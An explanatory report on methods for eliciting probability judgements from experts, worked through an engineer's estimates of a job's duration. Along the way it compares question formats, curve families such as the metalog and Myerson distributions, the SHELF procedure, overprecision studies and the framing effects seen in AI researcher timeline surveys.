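To widen the range from 60% to 80% confidence, the analyst multiplies both distances from the best guess by 80/60, or 1.33. The lower distance grows from 4 weeks to 5.3 and the upper distance from 16 weeks to 21.3, so the range becomes 6.7 to 33.3 weeks.

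The alternative is to borrow the shape of the normal curve. On that curve, the middle 60% extends 0.84 standard deviations either side of the centre and the middle 80% extends 1.28, so the distances grow by a factor of 1.28/0.84, or 1.52. This gives 5.9 to 36.4 weeks. At higher levels of confidence, the two rules move far apart:

| Confidence wanted | Linear rule (weeks) | Normal-curve rule (weeks) |
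|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6.7 to 33.3 | 5.9 to 36.4 |
| 90% | 6.0 to 36.0 | 4.2 to 43.3 |
| 95% | 5.7 to 37.3 | 2.7 to 49.3 |
| 99% | 5.4 to 38.4 | −0.2 to 61.0 |

The linear rule is exactly right if every duration from 5.3 to 38.7 weeks is equally likely and no others are possible. But then 12 weeks would be no more likely than 30, and it would be odd to call it a best guess. If durations become less likely the further they are from 12 weeks, each extra week of range adds less probability than the one before. Widening the range by a third therefore raises its probability by less than a third, so the linear rule's "80%" range has less than an 80% chance of containing the truth. For any distribution that peaks at the best guess, the linear rule never makes a range too wide and usually makes it too narrow.

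When the analyst has to narrow a range, the linear rule instead leaves it too wide. If the engineer were 95% sure of 8 to 28 weeks, the linear rule would give an 80% range of 8.6 to 25.5 weeks, while the normal-curve rule would give 9.4 to 22.5.

For a quantity with a clear peak, the normal-curve rule is therefore the better default, but it is still an assumption, and nothing in the engineer's four answers supports it. If the job could end up in court, the late tail may be longer than a normal curve allows, and then 36.4 weeks is too early as well. The table also shows that the normal-curve rule gives a negative duration at 99%. The linear rule can do the same. If someone is 50% sure of 2 to 20 weeks, with a best guess of 12, it gives a 90% range that starts at −6 weeks.

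An analyst can reasonably rescale from 60% to 80%, where the rules differ by three weeks at the upper end, but not from 60% to 99%, where they differ by 23 weeks. If the engineer is still available, it's better to show her the new range and ask whether she is 80% sure of it. Both rules will give ranges that are too narrow if the ranges she calls 60% certain contain the truth only 45% of the time.

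### How well the four-step question works

Speirs-Bridge and colleagues ran three small studies. In the first two, 21 and 24 epidemiologists and public health experts predicted rates of infectious disease, and in the third, 34 ecologists and biologists predicted the sizes of marine invertebrate populations. Across the three studies, intervals that should have contained the truth 80% of the time did so only 68.1% of the time, a shortfall of 11.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 20.3). Speirs-Bridge and colleagues call this a substantial improvement on earlier studies, but those studies asked different people different questions, so part of the difference may not be due to the four steps.

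The second and third studies test this more directly, because they compared the four-step question with a three-point one that fixed the confidence level in advance. Overprecision was 0.61 standard deviations lower with the four-step question. That would be a fairly large effect, but with so few experts the confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 1.18, so the true effect could be too small to matter.

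In the four-step question, the best guess comes after the range because people who start from a best guess might stay too close to it when setting the bounds. Having to imagine the extremes first might also lead them to think of more evidence and guess better. Earlier research on the order was contradictory. Block and Harper found in 1991 that starting with a best guess made people less overprecise, but Russo and Schoemaker found in 1992 that it made them more overprecise.

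Three online experiments in 2020 tested whether the order of the best guess and the range matters. Adults from Canada and the US answered 18 questions, such as what percentage of an adult's bones are in the head. Half gave their best guess first and half gave it last. Among the 550 people who gave usable answers, the order made no significant difference to the width of the ranges, people's confidence in them or how often the ranges contained the truth. It significantly affected the accuracy of the best guess in only one of nine comparisons. When the results of the three experiments were pooled, the best guesses were slightly more accurate when they came last, by 0.29 standard deviations.

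In the same experiments, after linear rescaling to 80%, the participants' ranges contained the truth 65%, 67% and 62% of the time, close to the experts' 68.1%. Some of the shortfall could come from the rescaling, since the linear rule widens ranges too little when people are less than 80% sure. But it also narrows them too little when people are more than 80% sure, which raises the hit rate. Either way, a range from a four-step question is still likely to be too narrow.

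In the first two experiments, about a quarter of the sets of answers were incomplete or contradictory (for example, the best guess was outside the person's own range), which matters to anyone who sends out such questions by email. The share fell to 11% after the experimenters moved the task to the beginning of the session and reminded people that the lowest value should be below the highest.

### Judging a range instead of producing one

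The fourth step asks the expert to judge a range, which seems easier than producing one. Winman, Hansson and Juslin showed in 2004 that people were less overprecise when they gave a probability for a range they were shown than when they produced a range for a given probability. They also developed a procedure in which the questioner shows a range, asks how probable it is that the range contains the truth, and widens or narrows it until the answer matches the level wanted. For the engineer, the client might start with 10 to 20 weeks, hear "50%", try 8 to 26 and continue until she says "80%", which gives an 80% interval with no rescaling.

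However, Welsh and Begg point out that Winman and colleagues' participants were still somewhat overprecise when they judged ranges. They also cite an experiment by Ferretti and others in which people first produced a range and then evaluated it, with limited benefit. The four-step question has experts do nearly the same thing. Someone who has just chosen 8 and 28 weeks has already thought of reasons for those numbers, and may judge them less critically than a stranger's range.

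More-Or-Less Elicitation, or MOLE, is a computer tool that builds an expert's range from a series of choices between two values, so she never has to state the range herself. It starts with a range that is deliberately much too wide, say 0 to 60 weeks for the duration of a job, and repeatedly picks two values from it at random. The expert chooses the value she thinks is closer to the truth and states how sure she is, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty. If she is certain that the duration is closer to 20 weeks than to 50, the tool removes every value above the midpoint, 35 weeks. If she is then 75% sure that it is closer to 10 weeks than to 24, the tool adds a weight of 0.75 to every value below the midpoint, 17 weeks, and 0.25 to every value above it. After ten such choices, the remaining values form her range, and their accumulated weights form a rough distribution.

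An expert who works outwards from a best guess tends to stop at the first value that seems plausible, while one who starts with a wide range and trims it inwards stops much further out. The proposed explanation is that people hesitate to rule out values they would never have thought of including.

Welsh, Lee and Begg (2008), in *More-Or-Less Elicitation (MOLE)*, tested the tool on 36 students, who estimated how many circles were on a screen. The true number was between 100 and 300. Each student used four methods, ten times each:

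| Method | Average confidence | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum and maximum | 75.5% | 27.1% |
| Best guess, then minimum and maximum | 72.6% | 23.8% |
| Minimum and maximum, then a chance to revise after seeing more extreme values | 72.7% | 28.5% |
| More-Or-Less Elicitation | 100% (assumed) | 90.6% |

The tool's ranges were much wider than the others, which by itself would raise the hit rate. The result is more impressive because the tool's central estimates also followed the true number of circles, with a correlation of 0.64, while those from the other three methods had almost no relation to it. But the comparison was not quite fair, because the tool drew its pairs from 0 to 400, so students using it could see roughly what scale the answer was on, while students using the other methods could not. This would be a weakness in practice too, because whoever sets the starting range has to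 know enough to set it well.

Welsh and Begg later compared the tool with eight other methods in four experiments, including one on forecasting. It again gave much less overprecision and better best guesses. The tool's developers ran both sets of tests. Ten pairs of questions may be worth the trouble for the engineer's one job, but they probably aren't for a plan with hundreds of activities.

### The same question in two forms, put to thousands of researchers

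Most experiments on question form have used a few dozen people. By far the largest comparison comes from a series of surveys that asked AI researchers when AI would reach various milestones. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the October 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered. A random half answered fixed-probability questions throughout, estimating how many years it would take until a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having been reached. The other half answered fixed-value questions throughout, estimating how likely the milestone was within set numbers of years. Because the groups were large and randomly assigned, a difference in opinion between them is unlikely to explain a large gap in their answers.

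One milestone was the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the median answers:

| Probability given, researchers supplied the years | Years given, researchers supplied the probability |
|---|---|
| 10%: 5 years | 10 years: 10% |
| 50%: 20 years | 20 years: 30% |
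| 90%: 50 years | 40 years: 50% |

The first group reached 50% at 20 years and the second at 40. Grace and colleagues got 17 and 34 years when they fitted a curve to each person's three answers before averaging, so the curve fitting did not create the gap. The 2016 and 2022 surveys showed the same pattern.

Nobody knows what causes it. A tendency to avoid extreme probabilities and pull all answers towards 50% would have raised the second group's figure for 10 years, but that figure is lower than the first group's answers imply. The named years may have led the second group to think the milestone was decades away. The first group, who had to come up with dates themselves, may also have given too narrow a spread, as people do with ranges. Their 10% and 50% points were 15 years apart, compared with 30 years for the second group.

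The survey also shows how asking about fixed values can miss much of an expert's distribution. For the automation of every occupation, the median researcher gave probabilities of 0%, 2% and 10% for 10, 20 and 50 years. An analyst who wants to know when the probability would reach 50% has to extrapolate far beyond those answers. The group that received fixed probabilities estimated the number of years directly, with a median of 70.

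In the preprint of the survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) say that they do not know whether the form that produces later dates is more accurate, and they give both forms equal weight. They also count the effect as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts, since a change that ought not to matter changed the answers so much. The wording of the milestone mattered even more. With both forms combined, the researchers surveyed gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2047, but the same chance that they would be able to do every occupation only by 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats this 69-year gap as another framing effect, though some of those surveyed may have seen a real difference between tasks and occupations.

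None of these dates is a current forecast. AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, ran it again in 2024, but in October 2025 its *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon". The April 2026 review of forecasting methods relies on the 2023 survey. More recent forecasts are hard to compare because they use a different form. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked experts how likely it was that most of its panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and, if so, in which year. The median answers were 80% and 2050. An expert who gives both of those answers puts the chance by 2050 at 40% (half of 80%), not 50%, because the year applies only if the event happens. A client who asks how long a job will take "if it goes ahead" could misread the answer in the same way.

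With a single expert, the client can ask for the same judgement in both forms, which was not possible in the survey. Suppose he asks the engineer for the duration that has a 1-in-10 chance of being exceeded, and she says 28 weeks. If she later gives a 25% chance that the job will take more than 28 weeks, he can show her both answers and let her decide which one she believes.

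## Full probability distributions and how they are drawn from an expert

Experts don't have a complete probability curve in mind, so the analyst asks the engineer for a few judgements, draws a curve through them and shows her what the curve implies. In this example, her answers agree with the table of probabilities she gave earlier.

### Halves, thirds and chips

Bisection, or repeated halving, lets her answer without naming any probabilities. The analyst asks what duration the job is equally likely to fall below or exceed, and she says 14 weeks, which is her median. She then assumes the job will finish within 14 weeks and splits that range into two equally likely parts at 11.5 weeks. She splits the range above 14 weeks the same way, at 18 weeks. Her lower and upper quartiles (the 25% and 75% quantiles) are therefore 11.5 and 18 weeks.

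She can easily check her quartiles by asking whether she would be equally willing to bet that the job will take between 11.5 and 18 weeks and that it won't. If she would rather bet that it will, her quartiles are too far apart. She could also keep halving, for example by splitting the durations above 18 weeks into two equally likely ranges. This gives 21.3 weeks, which the job has a one in eight chance of exceeding. But each answer depends on the ones before it, so a misjudged median distorts all the later answers.

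In the tertile method, the expert gives two values that divide the possible durations into three equally likely ranges. The engineer gives 12.3 and 16.7 weeks. If she would rather bet on one range than on another, she moves the boundary between them.

In the roulette method, the analyst divides the plausible range into about ten bins and the expert places chips in them. With 20 chips worth 5% each, the engineer might do this:

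| Weeks | 8–10 | 10–12 | 12–14 | 14–16 | 16–18 | 18–20 | 20–22 | 22–24 | 24–26 | 26–28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Experts find it simple to place chips in bins, and they can see the distribution take shape as they do so. But 20 chips cannot show a 1% chance, so the empty last bin may only mean that its probability is worth less than half a chip, not that it is zero. People are also tempted to arrange the chips into a nice shape instead of thinking about each bin.

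Another problem is that people tend to spread probability evenly over whatever bins they see. In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, O'Hagan reports asking people on one of his courses how many medals China would win at the next summer Olympics. Those who saw a single bin for "less than 60" gave it 7.7% on average, while those who saw the same outcomes split into two bins gave the two a total of 10.4%. The sample was small, but the result fits older experiments.

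The values an analyst names can also pull the expert's answers towards them. O'Hagan asked roughly 180 people for the probability that the 2011 census had counted more than 8 million Muslims in England and Wales, and the probability that it had counted more than 2 million. Those asked about 8 million first gave higher probabilities for both. Bisection and tertiles avoid this effect because the expert supplies every number.

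### One session of the Sheffield framework

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) builds these questions into a procedure designed to counter such biases. O'Hagan describes a session he ran in July 2014 for a study commissioned by the UK's Department of Health. Five experts, including an epidemiologist and a director of public health, estimated the percentage change by 2035 in the rate of long-term illness among people aged 85 and over.

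SHELF starts with an evidence dossier. The organisers draft it and the experts add what they know. Everyone keeps it at hand during the session so that they don't overlook other evidence in favour of recent or personal experience. In 2014 the experts spent the morning on the dossier, training and a practice question, and began the real question at 14:15.

Each expert first privately wrote down a lower and an upper limit, set so that a true value outside them would be very surprising. In SHELF, experts are asked to test such limits by imagining a report that the value lies just beyond them. If the engineer would believe a report that the job had taken 29 weeks, rather than suspect a mistake in it, her upper limit of 28 is too low. Setting the limits makes experts think about extremes before they settle on a central value. SHELF attaches no probability to the limits, because people don't reliably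 distinguish a 95% limit from a 99% one.

The experts then privately gave their medians and quartiles. SHELF also allows chips at this stage, but its guidance recommends quartiles or tertiles, because people tend to spread chips too evenly or to arrange them into a nice shape. Software fitted a curve to each set of answers, and the facilitator showed the group all five curves. The curves differed widely, so the experts explained their reasons, referring to the dossier.

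A discussion like this rarely produces real agreement, so SHELF asks the group what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing everyone. The facilitator then changed the form of the question, naming three values and asking what probability the observer would give to the quantity being above or below each. Naming values does less harm after a discussion that has already raised many numbers, and a new question stops experts from negotiating a compromise between their medians.

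The group gave a 20% probability to a rise of more than 4%, although all but one of the experts had privately given it at least 25%. When a group is more confident than its members were individually, discussion may have made it overconfident. O'Hagan challenged the figure, and the experts had reasons for keeping it, but he regrets that the written record omits this exchange.

In the last stage, the experts gave feedback on curves fitted to their judgements. They rejected the first curve because it was symmetrical and their judgements were not. The second was a lognormal curve that started at −2%, and O'Hagan pointed out that it gave zero probability to a fall of more than 2%. The experts accepted this as close enough. If they had objected, they could have revised their probabilities or tried another curve.

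O'Hagan says experts in his sessions have always managed to agree on the impartial observer's distribution. This shows that the procedure produces an answer, but not that the answer is accurate. He also says nobody can yet tell which of the leading elicitation procedures is best, because researchers have not run the large randomised comparisons with real experts needed to find out.

### Fitting a curve to three quantiles

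With a single expert there is no group stage, and the analyst fits the curve to her own answers. The engineer's three points are 11.5, 14 and 18 weeks, with cumulative probabilities of 25%, 50% and 75%. The analyst chooses a family of curves and adjusts its parameters until the curve's cumulative probabilities $F(x_i)$ come as close as possible to the stated ones $p_i$, for instance by minimising

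$$\sum_{i=1}^{3}\bigl(F(x_i) - p_i\bigr)^2$$

Two common choices are the lognormal and the gamma, another family with a long tail on the high side. Each has two adjustable parameters, so neither can usually hit three points exactly. Suppose the analyst takes the engineer's best case of 8 weeks as a firm lower limit and starts both curves there. The best fits are:

| | Engineer's answer | Lognormal | Gamma |
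|---|---|---|---|
| 25% quantile (weeks) | 11.5 | 11.5 | 11.4 |
| 50% quantile (weeks) | 14 | 14.0 | 14.1 |
| 75% quantile (weeks) | 18 | 18.1 | 17.9 |
| Chance of more than 20 weeks | not asked | 18% | 16% |
| Chance of more than 28 weeks | not asked | 6% | 3% |
| Chance of more than 40 weeks | not asked | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| 99% quantile (weeks) | not asked | 44 | 33 |

Both curves match the engineer's quartiles to within about a day, but their 99% quantiles are 11 weeks apart, and the lognormal makes a job of more than 40 weeks about eight times as likely as the other curve does. The engineer said nothing about how probability is spread beyond week 18, so that part of each curve comes from the analyst's choice of family.

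How much the choice of curve matters depends on the question. If a penalty clause starts at 20 weeks, the client can use either curve, because a 16% chance and an 18% chance will rarely lead to different decisions. But if the client needs a reserve that will be too small only one time in a hundred, its size depends on which curve they use.

### Curves that pass through every point

A small misfit at the quartiles is harmless here, but Hadlock and Bickel note in *Johnson Quantile-Parameterized Distributions* that best-fit curves often miss an expert's points by more. Their family of distributions passes exactly through three quantiles once the expert has also given the distribution's limits. *Quantile-Parameterized Distributions for Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (Perepolkin, Lindström and Sahlin, 2025) reviews several such families, which use the expert's quantiles as parameters.

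One of the earliest is the Myerson distribution, a lognormal that can start anywhere. If $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ are the lower quartile, median and upper quartile, the value with cumulative probability $u$ is

$$Q(u) = q_2 + (q_3 - q_2)\,\frac{\beta^{\kappa(u)} - 1}{\beta - 1}, \qquad \beta = \frac{q_3 - q_2}{q_2 - q_1}, \qquad \kappa(u) = \frac{z(u)}{z(0.75)}$$

where $z(u)$ is the quantile of the standard normal curve. The ratio $\beta$ measures how lopsided the answers are. When it equals 1, the formula gives an ordinary normal curve. The engineer's $\beta$ is 4/2.5, or 1.6, which makes the curve start at 7.3 weeks. Replacing the normal quantile $z(u)$ with $\ln\frac{u}{1-u}$, the quantile of the similar but heavier-tailed logistic curve, gives a version with a longer tail.

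The metalog, which Keelin published in 2016, is more flexible. Keelin, Chrisman and Savage (2019), in *The Metalog Distributions and Extremely Accurate Sums of Lognormals in Closed Form*, write out nine terms of it, beginning with

$$Q(u) = a_1 + a_2 \ln\frac{u}{1-u} + a_3\,(u - 0.5)\ln\frac{u}{1-u} + a_4\,(u - 0.5) + \dots$$

The analyst uses as many terms as there are quantiles and finds the coefficients directly by solving linear equations. For the engineer's three points, $a_1$ is 14, $a_2$ is 2.96 and $a_3$ is 2.73. In tests by Keelin and colleagues, a nine-term metalog matched the cumulative probabilities of sums of up to 100 independent lognormal quantities to within one percentage point.

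The metalog in this form has no lower limit, so it gives the job a tiny chance of a negative duration. To impose a lower limit of 8 weeks, the analyst fits the same formula to the logarithm of the time beyond 8 weeks. The limit is an assumption. In SAS's *Fitting a distribution to an expert's opinion*, a worked example about a project's duration, the analyst assumes that the project takes at least 10 days.

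All four of these curves pass exactly through 11.5, 14 and 18 weeks:

| Curve | 95% quantile (weeks) | 99% quantile (weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| Metalog, no lower limit | 26 | 34 |
| Myerson, normal version | 28 | 41 |
| Myerson, logistic version | 31 | 55 |
| Metalog, lower limit of 8 weeks | 31 | 56 |

The exact fit does not determine the tail. The two metalogs differ by 22 weeks at the 99% quantile only because one has a lower limit.

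Suppose the engineer also says that the job has a 1-in-20 chance of exceeding 28 weeks. If the analyst adds this as a fourth point, the 99% quantiles of the two metalogs become 38 and 42 weeks, and the gap shrinks from 22 weeks to 4. Perepolkin and colleagues suggest a similar use of an extra quantile, to check whether the chosen curve's tail is heavy enough and to switch to a curve with a heavier tail if it isn't.

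The metalog also fails for some reasonable answers. If the engineer's quartiles were 12, 14 and 20 weeks, the three-term formula would put her 5% quantile at 12.9 weeks, above her 25% quantile of 12, which is impossible in any distribution. The analyst has to check for such cases and may have to accept an approximate fit or choose another family. The check becomes harder as the number of terms grows.

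### Whether a curve claims more than the expert knows

These examples give some force to an old complaint about elicited distributions, that they put words in the expert's mouth. The argument goes like this:

1. The engineer made five judgements, namely two limits and three quantiles.
2. A full distribution states a probability for every possible range of durations.
3. Many distributions agree with her five judgements but disagree about other ranges, sometimes by a lot.
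4. Nothing she said favours one of these distributions over the others.
5. So most of what the chosen curve states is the analyst's opinion, and presenting the curve as hers claims more than she knows.

The first three premises are hard to dispute. The fourth is true when she finishes answering, but it need not stay true. The analyst can tell her that the lognormal implies a 6% chance of more than 28 weeks and the gamma a 3% chance, and ask which is closer to what she thinks. If she chooses one, the tail becomes her judgement too. Falconer and colleagues cite earlier reviews that found instant visual feedback helpful in elicitation. But she may accept whatever the screen shows, especially for outcomes so rare that she has no real opinion about them. She is less likely to do this if she sees two rival curves instead of one.

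Another reply is to accept the argument and check whether the overclaiming does any damage. The analyst repeats the calculation with several families of distributions. If the decision stays the same, it did not depend on the part that the analyst made up. If the decision changes, the client has learned which part of the distribution needs more work.

The most cautious reply is to report every distribution that fits. A probability box, or p-box, gives the lowest and highest cumulative probability at each value that are compatible with the expert's answers. From the engineer's quartiles alone, the chance that the job will take more than 20 weeks is somewhere between 0 and 25%. If 8 and 28 weeks are firm limits, her mean lies between

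$$\frac{8 + 11.5 + 14 + 18}{4} = 12.9 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{11.5 + 14 + 18 + 28}{4} = 17.9 \text{ weeks.}$$

Without a firm upper limit, the mean could be arbitrarily high. A p-box can also represent a vague answer, such as a median "somewhere between 13 and 15 weeks", while a single curve requires one number.

The p-box's weakness is that it includes distributions no engineer would believe. The mean reaches 17.9 weeks only if the job will take almost exactly 11.5, 14, 18 or 28 weeks and nothing in between. The engineer knows at least that nearby durations are about equally likely, and the box leaves this out. The curve has the opposite problem because it includes more detail than she knows.

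If a decision depends on one value, the analyst doesn't need a curve and can ask the expert about that value directly. For a simulation that needs the whole distribution, a fitted curve is acceptable as long as the analyst has shown the expert its tail and tried at least one other family of distributions. The argument against fitted curves is strongest, and correct, when the analyst quotes a 99% quantile from a curve fitted to quartiles.

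### Distributions and overprecision

Making an expert consider every possible outcome might also correct overprecision. Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, tested this with a method they call Subjective Probability Interval Estimates (SPIES). Respondents see the whole range of outcomes divided into bins and give each bin a probability, so that the probabilities add up to 100%. The method resembles the roulette method, with percentages instead of chips.

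To get a 90% range from these answers, the researchers started with the most probable bin and added neighbouring bins until they reached 90%, using only part of the last one if necessary. Applied to the engineer's original table, the same procedure gives an 80% range of 10 to 22 weeks. They compared the results with 90% ranges that people stated directly:

| What people estimated | Number of people | Hit rate of stated 90% ranges | Hit rate of 90% ranges from bins |
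|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature in Pittsburgh a month ahead | 103 | 73.8% | 88.3% |
| Temperature in Washington a month ahead | 116 | 29.2% | 73.9% |
| Years in which US presidents were first elected | 334 | 54.3% | 76.9% |

Using bins raised the hit rate in every experiment, but only in the first did it come close to 90%. In the third experiment, ranges from bins hit more often because they were twice as wide, at 36 years against 18 for stated ranges. They were no better centred on the truth. People who stated ranges after using bins gave wider ones than people who had not yet used them (20.8 years against 15.6), which suggested that using bins had changed how they thought.

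Hu and Simmons, in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, doubted that the wider ranges showed what people believed. People shown a row of empty bins may feel obliged to put something in each, even those they consider impossible. In ten preregistered studies, Hu and Simmons asked participants to make a prediction, such as how many points a football team would score, and randomly assigned only some of them to fill in bins. All participants then answered the same questions about how confident they were in their prediction. In one study, participants could also bet 20 cents on it.

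Filling in bins usually raised people's confidence, although Hu and Simmons had expected it to do the opposite. When people predicted basketball scores, those who had filled in bins rated their predictions about 5 percentage points more likely to be within 5 points of the real score. The bins didn't make predictions more accurate, and people were already too confident. In the football study with the bets, participants gave their predictions a 60.5% chance of being within 5 points, but only 37.7% were. Some of the ten studies found no clear effect, and none found a significant decrease in confidence.

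The two sets of experiments are compatible because they measured different parts of people's beliefs. Haran and colleagues measured the width of 90% ranges, while Hu and Simmons asked how probable the outcomes close to the best guess were. A distribution can be wide and still put most of its probability near the best guess. Suppose someone guesses 12 weeks, then puts 60% on the bin from 10 to 14 weeks and 4% on each of ten other four-week bins. Her 90% range is 34 weeks wide, which suggests little confidence, yet she is 60% sure that the answer is within two weeks of her guess. In most of the studies where they could check, Hu and Simmons found that the ranges calculated from the bins were wider than stated ones, as Haran and colleagues had found, and that confidence in the prediction did not fall.

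Two further studies by Hu and Simmons help to explain this. Some participants ticked every bin that might contain the answer before dividing up the probability. Ticking alone barely changed their confidence, so the increase came from assigning the probabilities. People put most of the probability near their own prediction, and seeing it there may have convinced them that they had been right. But more than 60% also gave some probability to bins they had just left unticked, which supports the suspicion that the row of bins widens the ranges. Hu and Simmons also tried to reproduce the lasting effect on later ranges and could not.

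Even if part of the extra width is an artefact, a client who needs a range is better off with one that contains the truth 77% of the time than one that contains it 54% of the time. Using bins isn't a dependable correction, though, because the width of the resulting ranges also depended on how the experimenters set up the bins.

Bins may help only if they cover the extremes. Rothschild (2012), in *Expectations*, had people distribute 100 units of probability over nine bins centred on their own estimates. Their distributions were slightly too narrow, about as much as the ranges other people stated directly. But people with narrower distributions tended to make more accurate estimates, so an analyst could use the width to decide whose estimates deserve more weight. This link was weaker or absent for stated ranges and for ratings of confidence.

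All these experiments used members of the public or students, and none tested bisection or a full SHELF session. The engineer knows much more about building jobs than these people knew about next month's weather, and a facilitator would challenge her answers. But until someone tests specialists, the client should assume that her distribution is still too narrow. To find how likely the job is to take between 10 and 14 weeks, he should use the 40% in her table. He should not ask her afterwards how confident she feels about 12 weeks, because filling in the table may have made her more confident in that figure.

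## Uncertainty about how one quantity depends on another

Clients often need to know how one quantity depends on another, such as how sales depend on price, how harm depends on dose, or how the length of a job depends on the size of the crew. Suppose a client can send four workers or six and wants to know how many weeks the two extra workers would save. Even if an engineer gives him a good probability distribution for the job's length at each crew size, the two distributions won't show how sure she is about the saving.

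The firm does each job once, with one crew, so nobody can observe how long the other crew would have taken. The client therefore asks how long the firm's jobs of this kind take on average with each crew size. In an invented example, the engineer expects an average of 20 weeks with four workers and 15 with six, and each estimate has a standard deviation of 6 weeks.

### Why two ranges do not fix a slope

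The expected saving is 5 weeks. Its standard deviation depends on a number that the engineer has not given, the correlation $\rho$ between her errors at the two crew sizes:

$$\sigma_{\text{saving}} = \sqrt{\sigma_4^2 + \sigma_6^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_4\sigma_6}$$

If her errors are independent, $\rho$ is 0, and learning that she had been too optimistic about four workers would tell her nothing about six. The closer $\rho$ is to 1, the more reliably an error at one crew size comes with a similar error at the other. With normal distributions, the results are:

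| Correlation of errors | Standard deviation of the saving (weeks) | 90% interval for the saving (weeks) | Chance that the extra workers save any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.5 | −9.0 to 19.0 | 72% |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | −4.9 to 14.9 | 80% |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.6 to 9.4 | 97% |

Her estimates for four and six workers do not change from row to row. The slope, in weeks per extra worker, is half the saving, so its standard deviation is 4.2 in the first row and 1.3 in the last.

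The errors in the estimates for the two crew sizes are unlikely to be independent, because most of what the engineer doesn't know about these jobs, such as how often crews will hit rock, would delay a crew of either size. If shared causes like these contribute a standard deviation of 5.7 weeks and causes specific to one crew size contribute 1.9, each estimate has a standard deviation of 6 and the correlation is 0.9. Shared causes make a comparison between the two crews less uncertain, although they made the total for ten jobs more uncertain. An analyst who simulates the two crew sizes separately assumes a correlation of 0, perhaps without noticing.

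The simplest remedy is to ask for a third range, for the saving itself. If the engineer is 90% sure that two extra workers would save between 0.6 and 9.4 weeks, the standard deviation of the saving is 2.7 weeks and the correlation must be 0.9. This works because she understands the quantity she is asked about, but many models contain coefficients that mean nothing to the people who know the subject.

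### Working back from outcomes

A regression model predicts an outcome from one or more inputs, each multiplied by a coefficient. In Bayesian statistics, the analyst starts with a distribution for the coefficients, called a prior, and updates it as data arrive. In their review *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling*, Werner, Bedford and colleagues (2017) warn that experts may find it too hard to state the coefficients directly, because they would have to understand how a change in each input affects the outcome.

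Experts in the nuclear industry have refused to estimate some coefficients. For example, one model gives the sideways spread of a plume in the air at distance $x$ as $Ax^B$, and few people have an opinion about $A$ and $B$. The analysts instead asked the experts how far the plume would spread sideways at several distances, then looked for a joint distribution of $A$ and $B$ that would produce those answers.

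Joseph Kadane and colleagues published the best-known method of this kind in 1980. Hosack (2023), in *Prior Elicitation for Generalised Linear Models and Extensions*, describes its two stages. Applied to the crews, they would go roughly like this:

1. The analyst chooses several crew sizes, and the engineer gives quantiles for the duration of a job at each.
2. The analyst fits a line to her medians by least squares, which gives the central estimates of the coefficients. Her other quantiles determine how heavy the tails should be.
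3. The analyst makes up a result, such as a job that took four workers 30 weeks, and the engineer gives new medians and quartiles as if it had really happened. The analyst adds more made-up results and repeats the questions.
4. From the size of her revisions, the analyst calculates how uncertain the coefficients are and how their errors are related.

If the engineer's medians are 20, 15 and 12 weeks for crews of four, six and eight, the fitted line falls by 2 weeks for each added worker. It passes through 19.7, 15.7 and 11.7 weeks, so it matches none of her medians exactly.

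*Flexible Prior Elicitation via the Prior Predictive Distribution* (2020) describes a version with bins, which the expert can choose afresh at each input.

Some analysts ask experts about the slope itself. In *Re-examining informative prior elicitation through the lens of MCMC*, Hahn divides the possible slopes into bins and asks the expert, for every pair of bins, how many times more likely the slope is to be in one than in the other. A form of averaging smooths out small contradictions between the answers, but seven bins require 21 judgements. Hahn's example uses ten years of data to predict December rainfall in York from November rainfall, with an imaginary expert who gives a probability of about 70% to slopes above 0.1. With so little data, a prior for the slope can change the estimate noticeably, in this case from −0.16 to −0.10.

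### Revising an estimate after a made-up result

The third step of the 1980 method is demanding because the engineer has to give new quartiles as well as new medians after each made-up result. Al-Awadhi and Garthwaite argued in 1998 that people are likely to judge ordinary ranges more accurately than ranges that depend on a supposition. Hosack therefore asks for ranges once, at the start, and then only for medians.

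The made-up result should not be too surprising, so Hosack suggests taking it from one end of a range that the expert has already given. The upper end of the engineer's 90% interval for four workers is about 30 weeks. The analyst asks her to suppose that the average for crews of four really did turn out to be 30 weeks, 10 more than she expected, and then asks for her new median for six workers. If she raises it from 15 weeks to 24, the correlation is

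$$\rho = \frac{24 - 15}{30 - 20} \times \frac{\sigma_4}{\sigma_6} = \frac{9}{10} \times \frac{6}{6} = 0.9$$

If she leaves her estimate at 15 weeks, the correlation is 0. An answer above 25 weeks would imply a correlation greater than 1, which is impossible, so the software can show her the permitted range before she answers. It can also show her what her answer implies. With a correlation of 0.9, learning the average for four workers would reduce her standard deviation for six workers from 6 weeks to 2.6 weeks. If that reduced figure seems too small to her, she should revise one or more of her answers.

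The made-up result is an average over many jobs. If the analyst had described a single job that took 30 weeks, she should have revised her median by less, because one late job may just be bad luck.

With five crew sizes, the engineer gives five ranges and up to ten of these revised medians: four after the first made-up result, three after the second, then two and one. She continues to assume each made-up result is true after the analyst introduces it, so she never has to forget one. The analyst can save time by stopping after the first four medians, but this assumes that the engineer would learn nothing more about the remaining crew sizes from the later made-up results. The analyst can check that assumption only by asking the skipped questions.

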